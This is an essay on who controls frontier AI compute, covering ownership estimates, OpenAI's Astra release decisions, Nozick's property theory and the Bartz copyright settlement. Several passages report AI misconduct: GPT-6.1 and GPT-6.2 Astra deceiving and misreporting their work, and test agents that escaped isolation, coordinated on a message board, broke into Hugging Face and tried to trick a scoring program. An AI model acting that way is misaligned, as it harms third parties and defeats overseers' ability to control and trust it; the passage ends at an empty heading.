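# Who should control frontier AI computing capacity, and on what grounds

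## Frontier computing capacity and who controls it now

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. At the end of 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Building such a system and running it for millions of customers both take a very large amount of computing power. The industry uses the word "compute" for the specialised chips that supply this power and the data centres that house and power them. Five American companies own most of the world's compute. A partly different group of companies uses it to develop frontier AI and decides who may use the resulting systems.

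People now disagree about whether these companies should hold such powers. Proposals for change range from licences and size limits to public ownership and international bodies. Each would move some power from one holder to another, so it helps to know first which powers exist and who holds them today.

### Inside a frontier data centre

A frontier data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers that each hold several AI chips. Most of the world's AI computing power comes from Nvidia's processors, which began as graphics hardware. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium. All of these chips do simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Fast network links let thousands of them work on one computation, and the rest of the site supplies electricity and carries away heat. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the world's stock of AI chips,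 puts a data centre's total power draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

Amazon's campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of capacity across all its sites at the time, enough electricity for about 1.5 million average American homes.

Chips differ considerably in speed, so a simple count would be misleading. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 processor, by dividing the maximum number of 8-bit arithmetic operations the chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The 700,000 chips in Indiana equal only about 470,000. Each such operation is a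 FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. The conversion ignores memory, the speed at which data moves, and software quality. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, so figures for the capacity to serve users are somewhat less accurate.

### Training, deployment and the shortage of chips

Training is the computation that produces a model. Over weeks or months, chips adjust the model's many billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on the training material. Deployment means running the finished model, and every user request requires new computation. Deployment capacity, also called inference capacity, therefore has to grow with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

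Developers can use the same chips for research and development or for serving users, so they have to divide their stock between the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between them in 2025, after giving research and development the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, or it could use the same machines to serve paying customers.

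Demand for AI chips exceeds supply. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. In the same period, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic had reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. While chips are this scarce, an owner who commits them to one developer leaves fewer for the others.

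### Five powers, and one request that meets them all

Control over compute consists of five powers, which different parties can hold. The first is ownership of the chips, which includes the right to sell them or use them as collateral for a loan. The others are running computations on the chips, accepting or refusing customers, stopping a computation already under way, and collecting the income.

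OpenAI owns very few chips and rents most of those it uses from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. If an engineer who pays for ChatGPT asks OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026 to find and repair security flaws in her company's software, her request will run on a machine that belongs to one of these companies, say Oracle.

A user first needs an eligible account. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations received the model on the first day, and subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and outside developers were to get it later. OpenAI chose who would get access, and it can close accounts.

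OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of screening. The company has trained the model to refuse certain requests for help with hacking, and separate programs called classifiers look for signs of misuse. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, so two subscribers on the same plan may ask the same question and be treated differently.

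If the request passes, it goes to Oracle's data centre. Oracle owns the machines and runs the site, so it could physically cut OpenAI off, and it could decline to renew the lease. Whether it may cut OpenAI off before the lease ends depends on the contract, and OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long terms. Oracle would find it harder to refuse this particular engineer, because its customer is OpenAI, which decides what runs on the rented machines. Governments may also have legal powers at several of these points.

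While the model works, further classifiers examine its reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the work continues. If a developer is using the model through the API, the interface for other companies' software, the task stops. OpenAI concedes that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

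A user or her employer pays OpenAI, and OpenAI pays rent to Oracle. Control and income are divided differently when a cloud company sells a developer's model as its own product, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. OpenAI may lack operational control of the chips Microsoft uses for this, since it cannot take them back for research. Before 2026 OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue from these products, and since a renegotiation in April 2026 it has received none. Anthropic's cloud partners also own the chips, but Anthropic pays for the compute, books all of the revenue, and passes on a share that Epoch AI estimates at between 20 and 40 percent.

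### Who owns the chips

The US hyperscalers, Epoch AI's term for the largest data centre operators, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total and Meta roughly a tenth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock at around 5 million H100-equivalents. Google's own TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

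These percentages are estimates, because no register of AI chips exists. Epoch AI calculates the number of chips sold by dividing chip makers' reported revenue by an estimated average price, then allocates the chips to buyers. It counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, because those companies designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to allocate, because Nvidia discloses only that its large cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half with the help of financial analysts, who attributed about 21 percent of the data-centre revenue in 2024 to Microsoft, 11 percent to Meta, and about 8 percent each to Amazon and Google.

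Epoch AI had no new analyst figures for 2025, so it used judgement to estimate Meta's share. Keeping the share at 11 percent would have implied that Nvidia's chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI drove that spending up sharply. This seemed implausible, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent. It then ran a simulation that draws many times from the plausible range of each input, and published the median result.

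The method is open to inspection and probably good enough to establish that ownership is concentrated, but it is less reliable for differences of a few percentage points. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI estimated that the five companies held about two-thirds of world compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Both editions show a rise, but the starting figure has since been revised from 60 to 63 percent, so at least part of the gap between the editions comes from revision and not from new purchases.

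The count includes chips once the maker books the sale, which can be months before they are running in a data centre, and it excludes unsold stock. Epoch AI also attributes ownership informally. Outside investors or the site's builder may own part of a data centre listed under one company's name, as with some of xAI's, and other sites serve as collateral for debt. The figures therefore indicate who controls the hardware in practice, but they are a poor guide to who would have to be compensated if a government took it.

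### Who uses them

The companies that use compute for frontier AI largely do not own it. In September 2026, Epoch AI published compute estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025, covering research, training and serving users.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
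| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

OpenAI ranks first in this table of compute used, but it owns very little compute. Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs search and advertising. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, may therefore have had less than OpenAI, though the ranges overlap so widely that the order of the first two is uncertain. Meta's laboratory also shares chips with other parts of the company, including the systems that choose posts and advertisements for users.

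The five medians sum to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then, so the five developers used under a third of all the chips sold. Their share of the chips in operation was larger, about 38 percent if installation takes one quarter and about half if it takes two. The rest run smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and scientific work. A rule that applied to every large holding of AI chips would therefore cover much computing unrelated to frontier models.

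The evidence behind the rows is uneven. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity it uses, and Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled those Nvidia sold that year. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. This competitor's estimate fits badly with the reported cloud bills. Anthropic spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI in 2025, but the memo's figure is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year might explain the difference. The available information about Amazon's campuses does support a total above one million H100-equivalents for Anthropic.

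At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's ownership series still ran only through the fourth quarter of 2025, and much has changed since. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs, which would make it an owner as well as a renter.

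The largest tenants' share of AI compute is probably growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20 percent and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and Epoch AI doubts that the chip industry could keep up with such growth for long.

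### The division by country

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling. The American share is higher than the hyperscalers' 71 percent, because CoreWeave and SpaceX are also American. A little under a quarter of the total belongs to neither the hyperscalers nor Chinese companies. Besides CoreWeave and SpaceX, this group includes smaller cloud companies elsewhere, firms that buy chips for their own use, and public research bodies such as the US national laboratories. It also includes what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support or arrange. These projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies rather than states appear to own most of them.

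China's headline share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 in breach of American export controls. But closing the gap with the American companies would take millions of chips, and smuggling on that scale seems unlikely. Renting may matter more, because chips that a Chinese company rents through a foreign cloud count as the foreign owner's. China's share of use could therefore be well above its share of ownership.

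So far, this section has grouped chips by the nationality of the company that owns them. Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not cover where the chips are located, and American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad. Location matters legally because one state may have authority over the company and another over the data center.

### Who decides on release: two cases from 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) refers to the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "critical" level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this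 threshold. It had meanwhile paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August, because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI then released the model but limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. A programme for defensive security work, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. The public version would review code for weaknesses but would not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model, again with an application procedure for "trusted defenders". OpenAI can therefore admit or exclude users for each capability separately. It defines the danger, measures the model against its own definition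 and picks the people it trusts.

In the second case, OpenAI withheld a model entirely. On 28 September it said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks its users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was also better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so the company was giving up something of commercial value.

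OpenAI made both decisions but owns very little of the hardware involved, so the ownership figures are a poor guide to who decides on a release. The decisions may well have been sound, but outsiders have limited means of judging because most of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI's own tests and statements.

The restraint over GPT-6.1 lasted about seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers and developers, at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The accompanying safety document, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra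 and Sol*, places the model at the critical level for cybersecurity. It is also the first model OpenAI has released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles the fault that had counted against GPT-6.1, and OpenAI again decided how much of it to accept.

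An outside check on the cyber capabilities came in December from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had both public Astra models attack a simulated company network, its hardest test of this kind. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended, so the results overstate what the models could do from outside a network. Customers had been using GPT-6.2 Astra for at least two weeks when the institute published its findings.

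## Claims to control based on how the capacity was acquired

OpenAI could decide when to release its Astra models because it had built them and had contracts for the machines that run them. A developer or chip owner who had to justify such power would probably begin by saying that it had bought or rented the chips, paid the engineers and made the product. This argument depends on how the company acquired what it holds, not on whether it uses its power well or whether someone else needs the chips more.

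The best-known theory of this kind is the entitlement theory, an account of property by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. It opens chapter 7 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In that book, Nozick argued for a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else.

### Nozick's entitlement theory

The theory has three principles. The principle of acquisition covers how someone may come to own something nobody owned before, such as unclaimed land. The principle of transfer covers how ownership may pass from one person to another, which can be by sale, exchange or gift but not by force or fraud. A holding is just only if every step leading to the present holder was a just acquisition or transfer. Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of Smith, who steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. Jones has no claim to the car because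 Smith had none to pass on. The principle of rectification applies where somebody has broken one of the other two. Nozick only sketches how it would work, which is to estimate what people would have held if the injustice had never happened and move actual holdings towards that.

In Robert Nozick's theory, the size of a holding does not make it unjust. He imagines a million basketball fans who each pay 25 cents extra to watch a star player, Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends the season $250,000 richer, and Nozick sees no injustice because every fan gave the money freely. LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* summarises his view that free exchange from a just starting position is just even if large inequalities follow. A critic who accepts this theory therefore cannot object to the American hyperscalers' 71 percent share of world compute in itself, and would have to find a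 fault in how they acquired it.

A court's ruling on what a company legally owns does not settle the moral question either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, the rights in question are "state of nature" rights, which people have whether or not a government recognises them. One can also use the three principles as a test of title without accepting the minimal state. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice*, assesses the theory of justice and leaves aside Nozick's argument for the minimal state.

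### Chips, models and income

A company that buys chips, builds a data centre and trains a model ends up holding the hardware, the model and the income from running it. It acquires title to each in a different way.

A company such as Oracle or Microsoft gets its hardware by transfer. It pays Nvidia the market price, Nvidia has paid its own suppliers, and unless someone finds theft or fraud earlier in the chain of sales, the company is entitled to the chips. The same goes for the land and the building.

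A developer that rents computing capacity acquires less than one that buys it. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the financial blogger capefearadvisors cites the terms of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX from SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. On Nozick's theory, Anthropic is entitled only to what SpaceX agreed to, so if SpaceX wanted the machines back, Anthropic's claim to them would last about three months.

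Anthropic leases some Google TPUs from a separate company, which bought them with borrowed money. capefearadvisors puts the debt at about $35 billion, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The news site Forkast gives $71 billion, which probably includes a second, preliminary deal of $36 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, it could lose the chips while still owning Claude.

Developers make trained models, as Anthropic made Claude, rather than buying them from a previous owner. Nozick holds that whoever makes something is entitled to it, provided that they bought or contracted for everything they used that belonged to someone else. Developers pay for chips, electricity and staff, but they have paid for only part of the text they use for training.

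Even a legitimate claim to a model is limited. Nozick allows an inventor to control an invention that would not otherwise exist, but not to exclude someone who later invents the same thing independently. He suggests that patents should expire at roughly the time when others would have made the invention anyway. Rival developers often reach similar capabilities within months of each other, so a developer's claim to its own model gives it no right to stop the others from building theirs.

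The income comes from customers who pay voluntarily, as Chamberlain's fans did, but a seller's right to the money depends partly on its right to what it sells. A printer who prints a novel without permission may have to give up the copies, and he owes the novelist some of the takings, but he still owns his press. A model is not a copy of the books in its training data, so on that point the comparison overstates the case against developers. It still holds for the hardware, because a complaint about the text does not make the press or the chips someone else's property.

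### The proviso and the shortage of chips

Whether someone may acquire a thing also depends on how this affects others. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that a person could take land from the common stock only if enough, and as good, was left for others. Nozick's weaker version, the "Lockean proviso", permits taking something if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use. A person who takes the only water hole in a desert and charges what he likes violates the proviso. It also applies to later sales, so nobody may buy up a holding that would have violated it if taken at the start.

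Nozick's test is whether people are worse off than if nobody had appropriated the raw materials, and in that world there would be no AI chips. Other developers therefore can't object merely because chips are scarce and they are worse off than if Anthropic had not rented all of Colossus 1. Nozick discusses a medical researcher who makes a new drug from ordinary chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher may refuse to sell to the sick, because they are no worse off than before the drug existed and others can still buy the chemicals. A developer that turns customers away is in much the same position. A company that bought up nearly all chip production would be harder to defend, because it would also leave others with few chips to build their own systems. Even then, someone would have a valid complaint only if they were worse off than if nobody had made AI chips.

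Nozick's proviso does not protect people who lose work to AI. He expressly excludes the harm a seller suffers when someone brings a competing product to market, so a translator whose clients switch to Claude has no complaint under it. Left-libertarians, who accept that people own their labour but think everyone has an equal claim to natural resources, would set a stricter condition. Their dispute with a data-centre owner would be more about land, water and minerals than chips.

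### Training on other people's work: the Bartz settlement

Developers used much of the text in their training data without asking its owners for permission. The owners can therefore object to how the model was made and to the income earned from it, but their complaint concerns the chips only indirectly. A writer who wins damages can collect from any of the company's assets, including its chips, as any other creditor can.

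The largest case so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024, and Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that he found training Claude on the books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but keeping more than seven million pirated books in a "central library" was not. According to the law firm Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), he left open whether pirating a book purely for training would have been lawful, because Anthropic had also kept the copies for other purposes. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, with a damages trial due in December 2025 and a possible liability in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

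The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval to the Anthropic settlement on 20 July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the usual minimum award of $750 and 2 percent of the $150,000 maximum. By April, rights holders had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to $101.6 million, which leaves $3,127 for each claimed work, according to a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan reproduced in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

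Milan received her first payment in November. Claimants are now getting about 70 percent, or about $2,200 per work, and she expects the rest early in 2027, once Anthropic has finished funding the settlement (Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026)). Under an earlier timetable, Anthropic would have paid in instalments until September 2027. Law firms have filed two appeals over fees, and one class member has filed a late appeal against the settlement's terms. The administrator reports on the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, that both parties consider the settlement effective, assuming no court allows a late appeal to proceed.

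Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and make the settlement payment, but it keeps Claude, its hardware and the rest of its income. One objector asked for AI models to be deleted, but the court held that this was beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic had stated that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. If this is right, the pirated copies contributed nothing to the commercial versions of Claude, and the authors are being paid for the copying and storage of their books, not for training.

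Whether $3,000 is enough by Nozick's standard depends on what the wrong was. If Anthropic had bought each book instead of pirating it, the author and publisher would have earned their share of the price of one copy, and Alsup had ruled that training on bought books was lawful. $3,000 is generous compared with that. Several objectors evidently saw a different wrong, since they asked for licensing schemes or an end to training on scanned books. Nobody knows what fee authors would have accepted for a licence, or how many would have refused one, so there is no figure to compare with the $3,000. Anthropic could afford the total, which equals about five weeks of the rent for SpaceX's machines, or 1.6 percent of the roughly $93.5 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public.

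Rectification proved difficult even with a named defendant and a list of titles. The class includes only books with a timely US copyright registration, so an author whose publisher neglected to register gets nothing. Authors and publishers of most trade books split the money equally by default, but textbooks have no default split. *Accord Anthropic* (Gary 2026) reports a complaint by the Textbook and Academic Authors Association that some publishers are claiming 85 to 95 percent. Some authors can no longer find their contracts, and others have contracts that long predate generative AI. These are one side's allegations, and the publishers may be within their rights.

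The settlement releases Anthropic from claims over copying up to August 2025, but not from claims over what its models produce. Some authors and publishers opted out and sued separately. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* lists further suits by music publishers, Canadian authors and news publishers, and one by Reddit over the use of its data. Anthropic disputes them all.

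### Public money, market power and electricity

Governments also contribute to frontier AI. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions research grants, public datasets, public compute, defence contracts, energy support and access to chips, and argues that a company that benefits from these owes something to society. How much this weakens a company's claim to its computing capacity depends on the form of the help. Support for a new site contributes to the hardware, while a public dataset contributes to the model. A defence contract contributes to the company's income, but the government receives a service in return.

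Subsidies are harder for their recipients to defend on Nozick's theory than on most others. He denies that a state may tax people for anything beyond its minimal functions, so a company that bought chips with a tax-funded grant bought them partly with money that the taxpayers were entitled to keep. The company would owe them repayment, but that debt would not give a government control of the data centre. Someone who considers the tax legitimate will look at the terms of the grant instead. If a government attached no conditions, the grant was a gift, and the government cannot claim a shareholding in return ten years later. Kalash sensibly wants governments to negotiate terms, such as a share of revenue or rights of access, when they provide support, but this is of little help with past subsidies.

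Market power mainly affects a company's claim to the income from its computing capacity. A company with few competitors can charge more than it needs to cover its costs and a normal return. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) distinguishes the ordinary capital income that AI generates from the pure profit that market power adds. Nozick would not call that profit unjust unless the company had used force or fraud or violated the proviso. People with a stricter standard of fair dealing may disagree, but overcharging customers does not invalidate the company's earlier purchase of its chips. In Nayebi's economic model, a more competitive market may leave less profit for the public to share, which is awkward for critics of concentration. This finding concerns how much a government could collect, and Nayebi takes it as a premise that the government ought to collect something.

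Data centres also strain the electricity supply. Kalash mentions this without estimating the cost to other users, who could lose in two ways. A utility may build power lines for a data centre and spread the expense over all its customers, including households. Or the company that runs the data centre may buy so much electricity that the price rises. Nozick would see no wrong in the price rise, since nobody has a right to the old price, but households that pay for the company's power lines have a fair complaint about how the company runs its site. The company can meet that complaint by paying its full share of the grid costs, without giving up any chips.

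### The collective-contribution argument and the owners' replies

Several of these complaints form part of a broader argument that the public is entitled to a share of frontier models because it contributed to them. The models depend on text that millions of people wrote, research that taxpayers funded, and languages that nobody owns, and no company could have produced all this itself. A bill for public shareholdings in AI companies is based on this reasoning.

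The argument has force because a model could not exist without the writing it was trained on, yet would barely change if the developer removed any one book. A rule that paid each writer for the difference their own work made would therefore pay almost nothing for an input the developer cannot do without. Bartz does not help here, because its payment per work does not depend on how much the work added to a model.

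The owners first reply that they paid for what they control. This argument is close to conclusive for chips bought at market price. It is weaker for the model, because the owners did not fully pay for the input in dispute.

Investors can also argue that they bore the risk. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and then fell back. A novelist whose books were in the training data would have lost nothing if Claude had failed. This is a good reason for investors to receive the profits on what the company owns, but it doesn't make the company the owner of something it took without permission. A smuggler also takes risks, and doesn't gain a right to the goods by doing so. Shareholders don't carry all the risk either. Broadcom guarantees much of the debt on the leased TPUs, and Kalash warns that public shareholdings could become a way of passing losses to taxpayers.

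The most important reply is that using shared knowledge does not normally create a shared claim to the product. An engineer who learned calculus at a public university does not owe mathematicians or the university a share of her fee for a bridge. In a related example from Nozick, a neighbourhood sets up a public address system and assigns each resident a day to entertain the others. Nozick argues that a man who has enjoyed the broadcasts for months does not have to give up a day when his turn comes, because people cannot give others benefits they did not ask for and then demand something in return.

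This reply works well for published science, because researchers released it for anyone to use and a developer who uses it leaves just as much for everyone else. It works less well for books under copyright, whose authors published them on condition that others would not copy them freely. Alsup compared training with the way a person reads a book, absorbs it and later draws on it in new work. The collective claim will seem weak to anyone who accepts this comparison, and stronger to anyone who thinks that copying millions of books into a commercial system is different in kind from reading. Nozick's principles do not settle this disagreement, because he never says how far a writer's rights over a text extend.

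Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a claim to money better than a claim to control. An unpaid brick supplier may sue for the price of the bricks but does not get to choose who lives in the house. Similarly, the public's contribution to a model might justify a share of the income. Justifying the power to admit users or stop a computation would take a further argument, and justifying control over the chips would take a longer one.

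### A rule of thumb for unknown histories

Rectifying an unjust acquisition requires records of what was taken and from whom. In Bartz, the parties had a list of downloaded files and could match it with copyright registrations. Nobody could trace the wealth that paid for the chips in this way, or the land and minerals used to produce them, whose ownership may go back through centuries of conquest and fraud.

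At the end of chapter 7 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers whether a society that lacks the historical information might use a simple distributive rule instead. He assumes that victims of injustice generally do worse than they otherwise would have, and that the worst-off group is the most likely to contain the victims of the most serious injustices, or their descendants, who are owed compensation by those who benefited. The rule might then be to arrange society so that whichever group ends up worst off is as well off as possible.

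This is very close to a principle of John Rawls, whose theory of justice Nozick attacks in the same chapter. Rawls saw improving the position of the worst-off as part of justice itself, whereas for Nozick it would be a substitute for missing records.

He offers the rule very tentatively, introducing it with "perhaps", saying only that it "might seem" to follow, and adding that the example "may well be implausible". He is mainly interested in which workable rule, given a society's particular history, would come closest to the results of rectifying every injustice in detail. He leaves that question to a full treatment of rectification, which the book does not contain. Mises Institute's *The Problem Stated* acknowledges that many writers consider this a major problem for the theory.

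Nozick holds that until someone has worked out how to rectify past injustices in a given society, nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments there, unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme. He allows that past injustices might require "in the short run a more extensive state", although he thinks that "socialism as the punishment for our sins" would go too far. A company that cites Nozick against a redistributive tax on AI profits therefore has to show more than that it paid for its chips.

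The rule of thumb does not fit the complaints about AI well. The known victims of the book piracy are authors and publishers, few of whom belong to the worst-off group in any society. Writer Beware calculates that the publisher Bloomsbury stands to receive about $21 million for its 14,087 titles. The rule is better suited to old and untraceable wrongs, which lie behind other fortunes as much as those made from AI. It also concerns how well off people are, and gives little guidance on who should run a data centre or approve the release of a model. A government could apply it by taxing AI profits and spending the money on the poor, without changing who owns the chips.

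## Claims to control based on risk, power and public benefit

A company could pay a fair price for every chip and every book and still run its machines in a way that endangers strangers, or use them to gain power over people who never agreed to it. Objections of this kind apply even to a holder that owns its compute legitimately. The main ones are based on harm, domination, equality among citizens and researchers, and economic efficiency. They support claims to different powers over compute, and some favor having few holders while others favor having many.

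### Harm to third parties

The argument from harm rests on the premise that owning equipment does not give anyone the right to expose others to serious danger without their consent. If running frontier AI creates such danger, the people at risk, or a public body acting for them, may restrict how a company runs it.

The clearest case so far occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden code. The models ran as agents, able to carry out long series of actions on their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another and from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they got round both restrictions through a shared software service, which they turned into a message board. They then broke into the servers of Hugging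 Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also took over part of an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study the risks of AI, examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it. The agents had already found a way to get the hidden codes by cheating, but they wrongly expected the program to reject those codes. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

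OpenAI's staff had chances to prevent this. One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people leading the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what the agents were doing. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It now believes the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

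Computing power also mattered, because agents that used unusually large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident. Greenblatt describes one that passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed a significant part of the research into cheating.

An opponent of outside control can accept all this and propose that OpenAI pay for the damage instead, but liability works badly when the victim cannot identify the culprit or the culprit cannot pay. Liability does give a company that must compensate its victims in full a reason to be careful, and the company knows its own systems better than any official does. But Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward publicly five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies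 say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent. If the same agents had disabled the hospitals of a large city, OpenAI's money could not have undone the harm, even if nobody had intended it.

Harm therefore justifies giving an outside body the power to stop a computation and some influence over who may use the most dangerous capabilities. Hugging Face could close its own systems but could not stop OpenAI's. Taking ownership or income from OpenAI would not have helped, because a government agency that ran the same tests with the same monitoring switched off would have endangered Hugging Face just as much.

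An outside body could use a power to stop computation only if it knew what was running. METR and Redwood saw about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the break-in went. The public still depends largely on OpenAI for information about both.

### Domination

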